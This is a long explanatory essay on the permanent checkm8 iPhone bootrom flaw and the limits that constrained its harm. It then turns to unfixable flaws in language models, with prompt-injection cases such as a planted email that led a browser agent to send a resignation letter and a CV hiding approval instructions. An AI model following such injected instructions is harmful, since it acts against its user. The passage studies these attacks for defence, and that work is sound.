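# Limiting the harm from a flaw that cannot be fixed: the checkm8 iPhone exploit and flawed AI models

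## What checkm8 could do and what stopped it from doing more

Checkm8 is an exploit that gives an attacker control of an iPhone, or of several other Apple devices, from the first moments of startup. It uses a flaw in code that Apple builds permanently into the chip, so no software update can remove the flaw. A pseudonymous researcher, axi0mX, released the exploit on 27 September 2019. It works on iPhones from the 4S to the X. In a conference talk, *The One Weird Trick SecureROM Hates*, developers who built on the exploit said that hundreds of millions of iPhones were vulnerable.

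A permanent flaw is one that its maker cannot remove from units already in use, or does not know how to remove at all. Checkm8 exploits such a flaw, but its harm was narrower than the word "unpatchable" suggests. Even without a repair, an attacker needed the phone in hand, lost control of it at the next restart, and on most models still could not read most of the owner's data without the passcode. Developers of AI models also release products with flaws that they cannot remove, so the phone case is worth examining in some detail.

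### How an iPhone starts

When a user switches on an iPhone, its main processor (Apple's term is the application processor) first runs a small program from read-only memory on the chip. Apple calls this program the Boot ROM or SecureROM, and most people who work with it say "bootrom". Apple's *Glossary* defines it as the very first code the processor executes and adds that neither Apple nor an attacker can alter it. Apple put the first security check there because a check that an intruder can rewrite gives little protection.

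The bootrom's main job is to verify the next program before running it. It checks the program's digital signature, a number that Apple computes from the program using a private key that only Apple holds. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the program came from Apple and that nobody has changed it since. The bootrom contains that public key and uses it to check iBoot, the program that loads the operating system. iBoot then checks the kernel, the core of the operating system, and starts it. Apple's *Boot process for iPad and iPhone devices* describes one more stage between the bootrom and iBoot on devices with an A9 chip or earlier. On all these devices, each stage runs the next only after confirming Apple's signature on it, an arrangement called secure boot.

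Much of the iPhone's security design deals with stolen phones. Lecture notes from MIT describe attacks a thief might try, including installing a version of the operating system without the security checks, or opening the case and writing a different system onto the storage chips. Secure boot defends against both, because the phone will not run either system even if the thief writes it to storage.

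The weak spot is that nothing checks the bootrom, because nothing runs before it. Apple's own phrase is that the code is "implicitly trusted".

Phones also need a way to recover from broken software. Apple provides Device Firmware Update (DFU) mode, in which the bootrom accepts a replacement system image from a computer over a USB cable. Older devices enter this mode automatically when the bootrom cannot load the next stage, and a person holding the phone can also start it deliberately. The phone will run the image only if Apple has signed it, but it has to receive the image before it can check the signature. In DFU mode, the most trusted code in the device therefore reads unverified data from an outside computer.

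### The flaw

The bug was a use-after-free, a common kind of memory error, in the code that handles this USB traffic. In a use-after-free, a program releases a stretch of memory but keeps its address. It later writes to that address as if the memory were still reserved, even though something else may now be stored there. An attacker who controls what the program writes can overwrite data that determines what the program does next, and so make the processor run his own code.

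The bootrom and iBoot share most of their code, including the USB part, according to a technical analysis on Habr, a Russian site for programmers. In the summer of 2018, axi0mX found the checkm8 bug while comparing a test version of iBoot for iOS 12 with its predecessor, a standard way to find out what a company has changed and why. Apple can update iBoot but not the copy of the same code in the bootrom of a phone it has already sold. Another researcher, littlelailo, said on the day of the release that he had found the vulnerability independently in March.

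Checkm8 affects devices with A5 through A11 chips, according to the entry Hatleback, Dormann and Manion wrote for the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), a US clearing house for software vulnerabilities, which published it in December 2019. For the full range of products, they refer readers to Malwarebytes' *New iOS exploit checkm8 allows permanent compromise of iPhones* (2019). There, Thomas Reed lists iPads from the second to the seventh generation, Apple Watch Series 1 to 3, and some models of iPod Touch and Apple TV, and warns that the list is probably incomplete. The version of the operating system makes no difference, because the flawed code runs before any of it loads.

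According to the CERT/CC entry, checkm8 allows arbitrary code execution. The phone's main processor runs whatever code the attacker supplies, at the one point in startup where no earlier check exists. *Tethered jailbreaks are back*, which the security firm Trail of Bits published the day checkm8 was released, explains that an attacker can start a modified kernel that Apple never signed, decrypt Apple's firmware using a key in the hardware, and switch on debugging features that Apple keeps off in phones it sells. All this works on a locked phone. Security researchers were delighted, because until then they had had few good ways to look inside a current iPhone. The last public exploit of this kind dated from 2010 and worked on no model later than the iPhone 4.

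### The three limits

The CERT/CC entry's paragraph on impact gives about as much space to what checkm8 cannot do as to what it can. Hatleback and his co-authors write that the attacker needs physical access to the device, which must be connected to a computer as it starts and be in DFU mode. They add that the exploit does not persist, because a restart undoes its changes to the device's software, and that an attacker without the owner's PIN or fingerprint cannot access information protected by the Secure Enclave, a separate processor that guards the encryption keys.

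Each of these is a limit, meaning a restriction on what an exploit achieves. A limit's enforcer is the component, person or physical fact that makes it hold. The CERT/CC entry states the limits without arguing for them. A defender needs to identify each limit's enforcer to know when that limit might fail.

An attacker must have the phone in hand to exploit the flaw, because the faulty code handles USB traffic in DFU mode, and that traffic arrives through a cable. A malicious web page or text message can't reach the code, since the bootrom finishes running long before the phone can load a web page. Reed's article at first left the need for physical access unclear, and he added it after speaking with axi0mX.

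The cable requirement is a strong limit because nobody can change the bootrom. That prevents Apple from removing the bug, but it also prevents anyone from making the bootrom accept data over Wi-Fi, so this route into the phone will require a cable for as long as the phone exists. A thief, an abusive partner or a border officer could still connect one, and Reed expected companies that unlock phones for the police to find the exploit attractive.

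checkm8 cannot alter the bootrom, because that memory is read-only. Some readers in 2019 took "permanent" to mean that it did, and Reed had to correct his article on this point the same day. The attacker's code is held in working memory, which empties when the phone restarts. The bootrom then runs again exactly as Apple made it, checks the signature on the next stage, and will not start anything that fails. This is why Trail of Bits spoke of "tethered" jailbreaks. A jailbreak is a modification that frees a phone from Apple's restrictions on software. A tethered one is lost at each restart, so the user has to plug in the cable and repeat it to get it back.

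AppleInsider's *The 'Checkm8' exploit isn't a big deal to iPhone or iPad users*, drawing on information from Apple, applies the same reasoning to spyware. An attacker could in theory install a program that records keystrokes, but it would not work after a hard restart because the secure boot chain, which starts from an intact bootrom, enforces the signature checks.

The protection from restarting has two gaps. Reed pointed out that an attacker could combine checkm8 with other iOS vulnerabilities and perhaps keep access after a restart. An attacker can also steal data before the phone restarts. For example, someone could take a phone for ten minutes, run the exploit, install malware and return the phone switched on. Once the owner types in the passcode as usual, the malware can read files as the phone decrypts them for ordinary use, until the next restart. According to Trail of Bits, nobody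 can tell from the device that checkm8 has been used on it.

The remaining limit protects the data itself, and it took Apple the most engineering. Every iPhone since the 5s has contained a Secure Enclave, a processor on the same chip as the main one, with its own startup code in its own read-only memory. Apple says in *The Secure Enclave* that it designed this processor to keep sensitive data secure even when an attacker has compromised the main processor's kernel.

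*Demystifying the Secure Enclave Processor*, an analysis by Mandt, Solnik and Wang done independently of Apple, found that even the highest privilege level on the main processor gives an attacker no access to the Enclave. A hardware filter blocks the main processor from the Enclave's memory, and the two exchange short messages through a mailbox. The main processor also hands the Enclave its operating system at startup, so an attacker could supply a modified one. But the Enclave's own bootrom first copies the image into protected memory and then checks Apple's signature on it. Apple designed the Enclave to shut down until the next reset if the check fails. Supplying a modified system would therefore disable the Enclave without giving the attacker its keys.

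The attacker's remaining option is to guess the passcode. Each Enclave has its own secret key, fused into the chip during manufacture, which no software can read, including the Enclave's own. The phone derives its encryption keys from this secret and the passcode together. As Apple's *Passcodes and passwords* explains, an attacker therefore has to make every guess on the phone itself and cannot copy the storage to faster computers and guess there. The Enclave also counts the guesses and processes no more after ten wrong ones, according to *Behind the Scenes with iOS Security*, a talk Krstić (2016) gave as Apple's head of security engineering. Apple now also has the Enclave impose lengthening delays between guesses. Restarting the phone does not clear these delays, so an attacker who can restart it at will cannot avoid them that way.

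The attacker's task is harder still because checkm8 works only as the phone starts, so he must restart it. Krstić sorts the phone's encryption keys into classes by when they are available. One class is always available. The others need the passcode, and the most lenient of them stays available once the owner has unlocked the phone after startup. Restarting discards any keys the owner's last unlock had made available, so the attacker gains full control of the phone but cannot read most of its files. The CERT/CC entry allows for a fingerprint in place of the PIN, but on Krstić's account a fingerprint works only after someone has entered the passcode once since startup, so it would not unlock the phone straight after the exploit.

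### How far to believe the third limit

The two processors were never completely separate. Mandt and his co-authors noted that they share some hardware, including the external memory chips and the power manager. On the chips they studied, the Enclave encrypted its part of that memory but did not verify it, so someone able to tamper with the memory could corrupt the Enclave's data but not read it. Apple later added verification. Apple's chips also have a register that records when a device has entered DFU mode, which the Enclave uses to restrict access to user data. But the bootrom sets that flag for DFU mode only on the A12 and later chips, and every phone open to checkm8 has an older chip.

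The CERT/CC entry describes the protection for affected devices in general and leaves out a more basic exception, which is that the iPhone 4S, 5 and 5c have no Secure Enclave. Carlos Fenollosa told owners of these models on his blog that anyone holding the phone could get at its contents if the passcode was weak, and that they should treat the data on a stolen phone as compromised. He thought extraction might take months or years with a strong passcode.

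An earlier case provides good evidence that this difference is real. Trail of Bits reports that in 2013 it used the previous bootrom exploit, from 2010, to get at user data by trying passcodes one after another. That exploit gave much the same access to the main processor as checkm8 does, but the phones had no Enclave to count the guesses.

The evidence for the newer phones was thinner in September 2019. Trail of Bits wrote on the day of the release that it was unclear how much access checkm8 gave to the Enclave, so it could not accurately judge the effect on privacy. Less than three months later, the CERT/CC entry stated flatly that an attacker without the PIN or fingerprint could not reach the protected data, but it cited no test. The claim rested on Apple's account of its own design, an outside analysis that broadly agreed, and the lack of any public demonstration otherwise. That is decent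 evidence, but only about the design, and researchers later attacked the Enclave itself.

### Luck and design

Nobody at Apple decided that an exploit for the bootrom should need a cable. The requirement followed from where the bug happened to be.

The bug could have been in the part of the bootrom that parses the stored image of the next program at every startup. An attacker who broke into a running phone over the internet, through an unrelated hole, might then have been able to leave a malformed image in storage for the bootrom to process each time the phone started. The attack would have needed no cable, and a restart would have brought the attacker's code back instead of removing it. So the second limit also owes something to luck. Apple designed the signature checks, but they keep the attacker's code from surviving a restart only because the bootrom starts uncompromised when no cable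 is attached.

Luck was only part of the reason, though. Apple did not plan for this flaw, but it had limited the places where a flaw could occur. Apple (2024) says in its platform security guide that its security hardware follows a principle of supporting few, well-defined functions, to leave less for an attacker to work on. A bootrom that did more and took input from more places would have had more places for bugs, and some of those bugs would have been worse.

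Trail of Bits reproduces an illustration of Apple's threat model, the list of attacks a designer sets out to withstand, and reports that the model for the Enclave included another bootrom exploit. In his slides, Krstić gives a broader requirement, that the Enclave must enforce its rules "even under adversarial AP" (application processor). Apple's engineers assumed that someone would eventually take over the main processor, by whatever means, and asked what should still be true afterwards, so they could prepare for checkm8 without knowing about it.

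A constraint is a restriction that a defender imposes on purpose, to create a limit or tighten one. Secure boot and the Enclave's cap on guesses are constraints, while the need for a cable is a limit that nobody imposed. Designed limits are not necessarily stronger. The need for a cable rests on a fact about hardware that no later event can change. The Enclave runs software, which has bugs and which Apple has to keep maintaining. The advantage of a constraint is that a defender can choose to have one, whereas no one can plan on the next bug being in the USB code and so requiring a cable.

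Limits and their enforcers can be combined into a bound, which is a stated ceiling on harm that holds while named preconditions and enforcers hold. One possible bound for checkm8 on an iPhone 5s or later has two parts. First, checkm8 does no harm unless an attacker connects the phone to a computer and starts it in DFU mode. Second, an attacker who does this without the passcode controls the main processor until the next restart, but can read only the data that the phone makes available without a passcode. The ceiling is higher if the Enclave fails to resist the main processor, the attacker has a second exploit to add, or the owner unlocks the phone while the attacker's code is running. The second part of the bound never held on an iPhone 5c.

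### What people were told to do

In 2019, CERT/CC knew of no practical fix and wrote that only replacing the device guaranteed immunity. Trail of Bits urged journalists, activists and politicians in particular to move to a phone with an A12 chip or later and to erase the old one. It recommended that everyone, whatever their phone, use an alphanumeric passcode instead of a six-digit one. Reed, by contrast, wrote that he would keep using his iPhone X until he had a bigger reason to upgrade, which he guessed might be the battery.

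These positions are compatible. The exploit had the same limits for Reed as for a dissident, but it required a capable attacker with the phone in hand, which is unlikely for most people and almost certain for someone who expects their phone to be seized. Replacing an affected phone was not always simple either, because Apple was still selling the iPhone 8, which has the flaw.

The advice about passcodes has held up better than the advice about which phone to buy. In June 2026 the security firm Paradigm Shift published usbliter8, a new bootrom exploit for the A12 and A13 chips (MacRumors, *Apple's A12 and A13 Chips Facing New Unpatchable Exploit*, 2026). Every phone that Trail of Bits listed as safe in 2019 has one of those two chips, so people who bought one avoided checkm8 but own a phone with a different permanent flaw. The advice about passcodes never assumed a sound bootrom. The owner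 sets a long passcode, and it is useful precisely when an attacker has already taken control of the main processor.

### Flaws in AI models

A large language model can also have something like a permanent flaw. A model flaw is an exploitable tendency in a trained model's behaviour, and two well-known kinds are jailbreaks and prompt injection. A jailbreak (the word comes from phones but means something different here) is user input that gets a model to do what its developers trained it to refuse. Prompt injection means hiding instructions in content that the model reads, such as a web page or an email, so that the model follows them as if its user had given them. For example, an assistant with access to someone's mailbox might forward private files because a stranger's email contained an instruction to do so. Developers can retrain a model, whereas Apple cannot change a bootrom, but developers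 do not know how to train these tendencies out completely.

That leaves the option Apple had, which is to limit what an attacker can do while the flaw remains. A developer can restrict access to the model, meaning who can give it input or obtain its weights, the numbers that make it up. It can restrict the model's tools, which are the functions the model can call, such as sending mail or running code. It can also restrict the model's affordances, which are what its surroundings let it do: the networks it can reach, the credentials it holds, what it remembers and how long it runs. Apple never had to build its cable requirement, and it had started building a second processor years before anyone published checkm8. A model's developers have to deliberately build nearly all of their limits, around a system whose usefulness depends on reading what strangers write and acting on it. Can such limits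 bound the harm from a flawed model in a way that a defender could state in advance, test, and rely on?

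## How checkm8's limits held from 2019 to 2026

In 2019, Schneier on Security's *New Unpatchable iPhone Exploit Allows Jailbreaking* relayed a summary of an interview with axi0mX. The summary listed the same three limits on checkm8 as the CERT/CC entry and ruled out remote use, even in combination with other exploits.

Forensic firms, jailbreakers and Apple have all worked on those limits since. On phones, the exploit still requires a cable, and a restart still clears it. The Enclave's protection failed on some chips and became stronger on another. All of the limits have proved weaker on one family of Macs than on phones.

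### Who had the phone in hand

Forensic firms, which sell tools for copying data off phones, mostly to police, quickly adopted checkm8. In December 2019 AppleInsider reported that one of them, Elcomsoft, was selling a toolkit that relied on checkra1n, a jailbreak built on checkm8. Prices started at $1,495. Elcomsoft meant the toolkit for law enforcement, but businesses and individuals could also buy it. By the end of the year, an attacker no longer had to understand the exploit or know someone who did, as he had in September, because he could buy a product that came with instructions.

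Three years after checkm8's release, *iOS Forensic Toolkit 8.0 Now Official* (Afonin, 2022) described it as "a common and widely accepted tool" among phone examiners. Afonin works for Elcomsoft, whose toolkit by then handled 76 Apple device variants, including 25 iPhones. The count includes the iPhone 4, which is vulnerable to an older exploit but not to checkm8. Tools built on checkra1n altered the phone's contents, which is a problem when the phone is evidence. Elcomsoft's newer version ran entirely in working memory and never started the installed operating system. According to Afonin, it left no log entries or changed timestamps.

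Figures on police use are harder to find. Afonin says little more than that it is "common." NIST, the US standards institute, publishes test results for phone-extraction tools, including Elcomsoft's toolkit and Graykey, a rival product from Magnet Forensics. These results are evidence of an established market, but they cover laboratory tests, not seized phones. The people exposed are those whose devices someone seizes, steals or finds unattended. There seems to be no public count of the phones police have opened with checkm8, so the size of this group is unknown.

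The difficulty of entering DFU mode has protected that group a little. Elcomsoft calls this step "probably the trickiest part of the process" in its instructions for iOS 16. The examiner has to hold down the phone's buttons in a particular order with precise timing, the steps differ between models, and Elcomsoft tells its customers to expect failed attempts. On a phone, then, the exploit requires physical access both because the phone must be connected by cable and because someone must press its buttons. Nobody had much reason to separate these two requirements in 2019, because on an iPhone they always go together.

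### Macs that a charger could attack

checkm8's limits failed on the Mac. Intel Macs sold between 2018 and 2020 contain a security chip called the T2, which also has the checkm8 flaw. As the security company ironPeak explained in *Crouching T2, Hidden Danger* (2020), Apple based this chip on the A10, the processor in the iPhone 7, and gave it a Secure Enclave of its own. The T2 runs a small operating system called bridgeOS, manages encryption keys, handles keyboard input, and checks that nobody has tampered with macOS before the Mac starts it.

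According to ironPeak's timeline, the researcher Rick Mark suggested in October 2019, nine days after checkm8's release, that it might work on the T2. In December he noticed that the version of the chip's boot code matched an iPhone's. A public jailbreak tool with T2 support followed only in September 2020. Reed had correctly warned that his 2019 list of affected products was probably incomplete.

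In a second post, *macOS Big Sur, the T2rminator?* (2020), ironPeak reported that the T2 can go into DFU mode without anyone pressing a button. USB-C devices exchange messages to agree on how much power to supply, and the standard lets manufacturers add their own. An accessory that sends the right manufacturer messages can restart the T2 in DFU mode. The post included a video of a T2 jailbreak that ran with no action by the user.

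The attack still needs a cable, but the attacker no longer has to operate it in person, because the owner can make the connection by plugging in a doctored charger. In what it called a brainstorm, ironPeak imagined criminals selling such chargers online and spies intercepting a shipment of Macs bound for a government office to fit implants. It also suggested, without giving evidence, that state actors had been using the method for some time. The video does support the narrower point that a malicious accessory could carry out the attack.

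A limit written for the iPhone would therefore have misled a Mac owner, even though "requires physical access" was true of both machines. An attacker must handle the iPhone itself, but can compromise a T2 Mac through a device they have handled if someone else plugs it in. An owner who guarded the laptop carefully for years could still be exposed by borrowing a charger.

The T2's position also weakened data protection. Many Mac owners encrypt their disk with a password, using a feature called FileVault. ironPeak noted that controlling the T2 does not immediately give an attacker the contents of such a disk. But because the T2 controls the keyboard, the attacker can record the password as the owner types it, then collect it later or have a malicious cable transmit it.

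### What a restart undid

Restarting a phone still removes checkm8. Elcomsoft's toolkit makes all its changes in working memory, so an examiner must run the exploit again to use the toolkit after a restart. This is only modest evidence that checkm8 cannot survive a restart, because examiners want to leave the phone as they found it and have no use for software that survives. The read-only bootrom and its signature check are still better evidence.

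ironPeak reasoned in the same way about the T2. Because the chip's bootrom is read-only, an attacker who wants to stay in control needs an implant or some other attached hardware, such as a malicious cable, to run the exploit again. That is a real limit, but it protects a Mac owner less than it protects a phone owner.

Restarting a phone removes the attacker's code from memory, even if the owner suspects nothing, but restarting a Mac may not, because the T2 chip stays on when the Mac is shut down. A doctored charger left plugged into the Mac can also repeat the attack each time the chip restarts, whereas a thief would have to get hold of a phone again.

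ironPeak warned that an attacker who controls the T2 could also alter the installed macOS, and it showed a compromised T2 replacing the Mac's startup firmware with a version that displayed a different logo. Such changes are made outside the T2's working memory, so restarting the chip would not obviously reverse them. ironPeak advised anyone who suspected tampering to reinstall bridgeOS from another computer.

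Apple narrowed the gap with software. macOS Big Sur, released in late 2020, checks the integrity of the Mac's system files at startup. It also brought bridgeOS 5, which, according to ironPeak, confined the damage from checkm8 to a single boot of the T2. A restart had given iPhones this protection since the exploit's release, and Mac owners who installed the update got something close to it about a year later.

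### Blackbird and the Enclave's misread check

In August 2020, eight months after CERT/CC vouched for the Enclave in its entry, researchers published a flaw in the Enclave that they called blackbird. ironPeak credits Team Pangu, a group of iPhone researchers. littlelailo, the other finder of the checkm8 bug, posted a short explanation of blackbird to show that he had known about it too.

The flaw concerns the hardware filter that keeps the main processor out of the Enclave's memory. On these chips, the main processor itself tells the filter which addresses to protect. Early in startup, it writes the beginning and end of the protected range into registers, which are small storage slots in the hardware that both processors can read.

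Apple's engineers had foreseen that a compromised main processor could write false addresses, leave the Enclave's memory open, and then overwrite the Enclave's operating system. So before the Enclave starts that system, its own bootrom checks that the registers are locked against further changes, and then that they hold the right values.

*Prove that I had blackbird* (littlelailo, 2020) explains that the mistake is in how the Enclave reads those values. The registers hold addresses without their last 12 bits, which are three digits in hexadecimal, the base-16 notation that programmers use for addresses. To protect the range from 1000000 to 2000000, the main processor writes 1000 and 2000. To check them, the Enclave puts the three missing zeros back. But the Enclave works with 32-bit numbers, which hold eight hexadecimal digits, so it loses any digit that it pushes past the eighth place.

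Suppose an attacker writes 101000 where the register should hold 1000. Restoring the three zeros gives the address 101000000, which has nine digits. The Enclave drops the leading 1, leaving 01000000. This matches the expected address, so the check passes.

According to The iPhone Wiki's *blackbird Exploit*, the memory controller, which enforces the protection, apparently has room for the ninth digit. So it guards an area that begins at 101000000, far from the Enclave's real memory. The main processor can now read and write memory that the filter should have blocked, and the attacker can use this to run his own code on the Enclave.

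Blackbird works on the T2 and on the A8, A9 and A10 chips, which are used in the iPhone 6 through the iPhone 7. Like checkm8, it is permanent, because the faulty check is in the Enclave's read-only memory. The attacker needs checkm8 or a comparable exploit first, because he has to control the main processor during startup to write the false addresses. He also has to repeat the attack after each restart. On the A8 and A9 he can reuse blocks of memory that he captured the first time, but on the A10 and T2 a new random key at each start makes the old blocks useless.

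The 2019 summary remained literally true, since checkm8 by itself does not get past the Enclave, but this helped owners less than it seemed to. Apple had designed the Enclave to withstand a hostile main processor, and the bootrom included a check for that situation. But the check depended on numbers that the hostile processor supplied and the Enclave misread. An attacker who runs code on the Enclave still cannot read the secret key fused into the chip, so he still has to find the passcode. But he may be able to remove the Enclave's limit on guesses, which would leave the passcode's length as the main obstacle. ironPeak listed guessing the FileVault password by brute force among the consequences for T2 Macs.

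### Two chips with the same flaw

Apple could not correct either bootrom, but it could change the software that the Enclave loads afterwards, and it did so in iOS 14, in September 2020. Afonin (2024), in *The Implications of Resetting the Screen Lock Passcode in iOS Forensics*, writes that the Enclave then disables the keys that decrypt the user's data if the device has started through DFU mode. Checkm8 works only through DFU mode, so using the exploit now also disabled those keys. The bootroms on these chips do not set the DFU flag that Apple introduced with the A12, so the new software evidently recognises a DFU start in some other way.

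Apple made the change on the iPhone 7, which has an A10 chip, and on the iPhone 8 and X, which have an A11, but not on devices with an A9 or earlier chip.

Examiners who knew the passcode could get around this limit. They could start the phone normally, turn the passcode off in the settings, and then run checkm8. Without a passcode, the data no longer depended on the keys that the Enclave disabled. But turning the passcode off permanently deletes some data, including Apple Pay transactions and downloaded mail from Exchange accounts, and it changes a device that the examiner is supposed to preserve. Sometimes the phone also required an iCloud sign-in first, after which the owner could wipe or lock it remotely.

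From this point the limits differed between the A10 and the A11. In July 2022, Katalov (2022) announced in *checkm8 Extraction* that Elcomsoft's toolkit could bypass the hardening on the iPhone 7. The toolkit used a public exploit for the Enclave to stop it from disabling the keys, so examiners no longer had to turn the passcode off, though they still had to know it. Without the passcode, the toolkit recovered only what an iPhone makes available before its first unlock, which Katalov called "honestly not a lot". Afonin's list of this material includes the call history, account names, draft messages and some location data.

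SANS, a security training organisation that does not sell the toolkit, told examiners the same thing about extraction through checkra1n. A full copy of the files requires the passcode, the jailbreak does not help guess it, and little is available before the first unlock.

The iPhone 8 and X had no such Enclave exploit, and in September 2022 Apple tightened the limit on them again. iOS 16 blocked checkm8 extraction on any of these phones where a passcode had been set at some point since initial setup (Katalov, 2022, *iOS 16*). Turning the passcode off no longer helped, and even the limited extraction before first unlock stopped working. An examiner who knew the passcode could still run checkm8 on such a phone but could not use it to get the files.

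The table sets out what Elcomsoft's toolkit could copy by this route in late 2022.

| iPhone | Examiner lacks the passcode | Examiner knows the passcode |
|---|---|---|
| 4S, 5 and 5c (no Enclave) | Everything, after the tool finds the passcode | Everything |
| 5s to 6s (A7 to A9) | Limited data | Full file system |
| 7 (A10) | Limited data | Full file system, using an Enclave exploit on iOS 14 and 15 |
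| 8 and X (A11), iOS 14 or 15 | Limited data | Full file system, only after turning the passcode off |
| 8 and X (A11), iOS 16 | Nothing if the phone ever had a passcode | Nothing if the phone ever had a passcode |

The iPhone 7 never received iOS 16, but that alone does not explain why the A10 did worse. Several iPads with A10-family chips did get iPadOS 16, and by April 2024 Elcomsoft's toolkit could still extract data from them without removing the passcode. Afonin attributes this to blackbird for the chips he names. Apple's hardening is software that runs on the Enclave, so an attacker who controls the Enclave can switch it off. The same kind of software held on the A11 because nobody had published a way to take control of that chip's Enclave.

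Elcomsoft sells the tools and has an interest in making its product sound powerful, so its remarks about competitors deserve some suspicion. Its account of the A11 is more credible because Elcomsoft was admitting, against that interest, that its product did not work. It had been ready to announce iOS 16 support for these phones when the final release broke it. Some other vendors, who had worked with test versions, had announced support days before that release. Elcomsoft concluded that the phones had become "practically invulnerable" to the exploit, at least until someone found a flaw in their Enclave.

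Its evidence covers only what its own toolkit could do. A firm that keeps its methods secret might do better, and the public did not know about blackbird until the month someone published it.

The limits on checkm8 did not protect the same phones from other attacks. Afonin mentions that Elcomsoft could install an extraction agent on phones running versions up to iOS 16.5.1, and that the agent extracted as much data as checkm8 while leaving the passcode in place. An iPhone X on an early version of iOS 16 was thus well protected against checkm8 but still open to a different attack by someone able to use the unlocked phone.

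Even so, the A11 is the most encouraging result in checkm8's history. Three years after the exploit came out, Apple made it nearly useless for stealing data from A11 phones, without removing the flaw. Apple could do this because a separate processor held the encryption keys. It could still replace that processor's software, and the processor's permanent boot code had no known flaw.

### usbliter8

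The A12 and A13 phones that Trail of Bits recommended in 2019 are vulnerable to usbliter8, which Paradigm Shift published on 18 June 2026. Affected products include the iPhone XS, XR and 11 families, the second-generation iPhone SE, several iPads, some Apple Watches and the HomePod mini, according to *La faille boot ROM usbliter8 des puces A12 et A13 d’Apple déclenche* (Martin, 2026).

This flaw is in the USB controller hardware, whose design Apple buys from Synopsys. Paradigm Shift's *Introducing usbliter8* (2026) explains how the flaw works. A computer opens each USB request with a setup packet that should contain exactly 8 bytes. The controller writes the packets into memory one after another and moves a pointer forward by the size of each. After every three packets, it moves the pointer back 24 bytes, to where it started.

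But the controller also accepts packets that are too short, and it stores these in units of 4 bytes. Three short packets move the pointer forward by only 12 bytes, but the controller still moves it back by 24, which leaves it 12 bytes before the start of its buffer. By repeating this, an attacker can move the pointer further back through memory and overwrite data that the processor relies on.

The A11 escapes this attack because its USB software resets the pointer after every packet. The A14 and later chips escape it because Apple appears to have correctly set up a memory filter that limits what the controller can overwrite. On the A12 and A13, the boot code leaves that filter in bypass mode. The A13 also signs some of the addresses that an attacker would want to change, which forced the researchers to take a long series of extra steps but did not stop them.

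Like checkm8, usbliter8 requires physical access, because both attack the handling of USB traffic in DFU mode and so need a cable. Two independent flaws in successive chips were both found there, which is some support for Apple's policy of giving the bootrom few functions.

Usbliter8 adds a small hardware requirement. An ordinary computer cannot send packets this malformed, so the attacker connects the phone to a cheap hobbyist board, such as a Raspberry Pi microcontroller, and the exploit then takes about a second. The requirement has not delayed anyone for long. *A12 usbliter8 BootROM sigpatches* (2026), published on 15 July, shows that Elcomsoft was already adapting the exploit for its toolkit. The original exploit gave its user few functions after the attack and did not work with standard software for restoring iPhones. Elcomsoft released a version for the A12 that removed both restrictions.

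Reports disagreed about whether a restart undoes the attack. MacRumors wrote that the exploit installs a handler, a piece of code that responds to USB commands, which "survives a device restart". The blog HackingPassion wrote that the handler lasts only until the device reboots. The researchers' instructions for their code, reproduced in codeKK's *usbliter8*, support HackingPassion's account. They call it a "tethered bootrom exploit", meaning that a restart undoes it. Their technical description is consistent with this, since the exploit overwrites the chip's working memory and cannot change the read-only code. Restarting an iPhone 11 should therefore remove usbliter8, just as restarting an iPhone X removes checkm8.

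The Enclave's protection is less certain. Paradigm Shift said that usbliter8 does not affect the Enclave directly but gives attackers more ways to attack it. The A12 and A13 do have the DFU flag that the older chips lacked, which helps protect the Enclave. Elcomsoft's July post describes control of the bootrom but does not report extracting users' files. In the summer of 2026, owners of these phones were in much the same position as iPhone X owners in the autumn of 2019, with a design that helped protect them but had only started to face serious attempts to break it.

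Those attempts may have started earlier than the public knew. On 7 July Magnet Forensics sued Mario Del Gaudio, its former contractor, and Paradigm Shift. Both companies develop hacking tools for government customers such as police, according to The Star's *iPhone hacking firm sues ex-worker over alleged theft of secrets* (2026). Martin reports that Magnet claims Del Gaudio worked for it from November 2023 to November 2024 on a secret capability, under the name MSG, that used the same flaw. In the complaint, quoted by 9to5Mac, Magnet alleges that usbliter8 is "in substance, the same capability".

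These are one party's allegations. If they are true, a supplier to police was working on the flaw at least 19 months before the public heard of it, while people who had followed the 2019 advice had no reason to doubt their phones' security. The court granted a preliminary injunction, and Paradigm Shift had to take down its article and code by 23 July. Elcomsoft had published its improved version eight days earlier.

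## Listing what an attacker needs to exploit a model flaw

The checkm8 flaw was clearly permanent because the faulty code was in read-only memory. Developers can retrain a language model, so a company that builds a product on a flawed one has to decide whether to wait for a repair or design the product on the assumption that the flaw will remain.

A developer that runs its model on its own servers can replace every copy in use, so a flaw is permanent only if the developer does not know how to train a model without it.

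### Why prompt injection is hard to repair

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C explains the difficulty by comparing prompt injection with an older flaw. He is a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which published the guidance in December 2025. In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into a form on a website, and the database runs them. Programmers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which keep the command separate from the visitor's text so that the database never treats the text as a command.

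A language model has no such separation. It receives one sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next token. If a recruiter's system asks a model to score a CV, the recruiter's instructions and the CV arrive in the same sequence, so a hidden line in the CV telling the model to approve the candidate may work as well as a real instruction. Developers can train the model to give priority to the recruiter's text, or mark where the CV begins, but David C regards these methods as attempts to add a distinction that the underlying technology lacks. He calls models "inherently confusable" and thinks it very possible that nobody will ever fully prevent prompt injection. He advises reducing the likelihood and impact of attacks, and considering not using a language model where the remaining risk is too high.

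Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) similarly concluded that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". The post concerns Atlas, a browser in which an AI agent can click and type for the user. OpenAI had trained an automated attacker to look for weaknesses in the agent. In one demonstration, the attacker planted an email telling the agent to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent came across the email and sent the resignation letter instead. OpenAI reached its conclusion even though it had already trained a new version of the agent against such attacks and given it to every Atlas user.

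*The Defense Trilemma* (2026) gives a mathematical argument that, under certain assumptions, a wrapper that rewrites each prompt before the model sees it cannot be a perfect defence. The proof treats prompts as points in a connected space, with a boundary between safe and unsafe ones, and assumes that the wrapper leaves safe prompts unchanged and gives similar prompts similar rewrites. A series of safe prompts can come closer and closer to a prompt on the boundary. The wrapper changes none of them, and because its rewrites cannot jump, it cannot change that boundary prompt either. It can change prompts very near the boundary prompt only slightly. The theorem does not cover most other defences, including filters that block a prompt outright, checks on the model's output, human review and changes to the model itself.

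### Attackers who adapt

The best experimental evidence that repairs fail is *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), which tested 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The developers of most of these defences had reported that almost no attacks succeeded, but they had generally tested against fixed lists of known attacks or automated searches that ignored how the defence worked.

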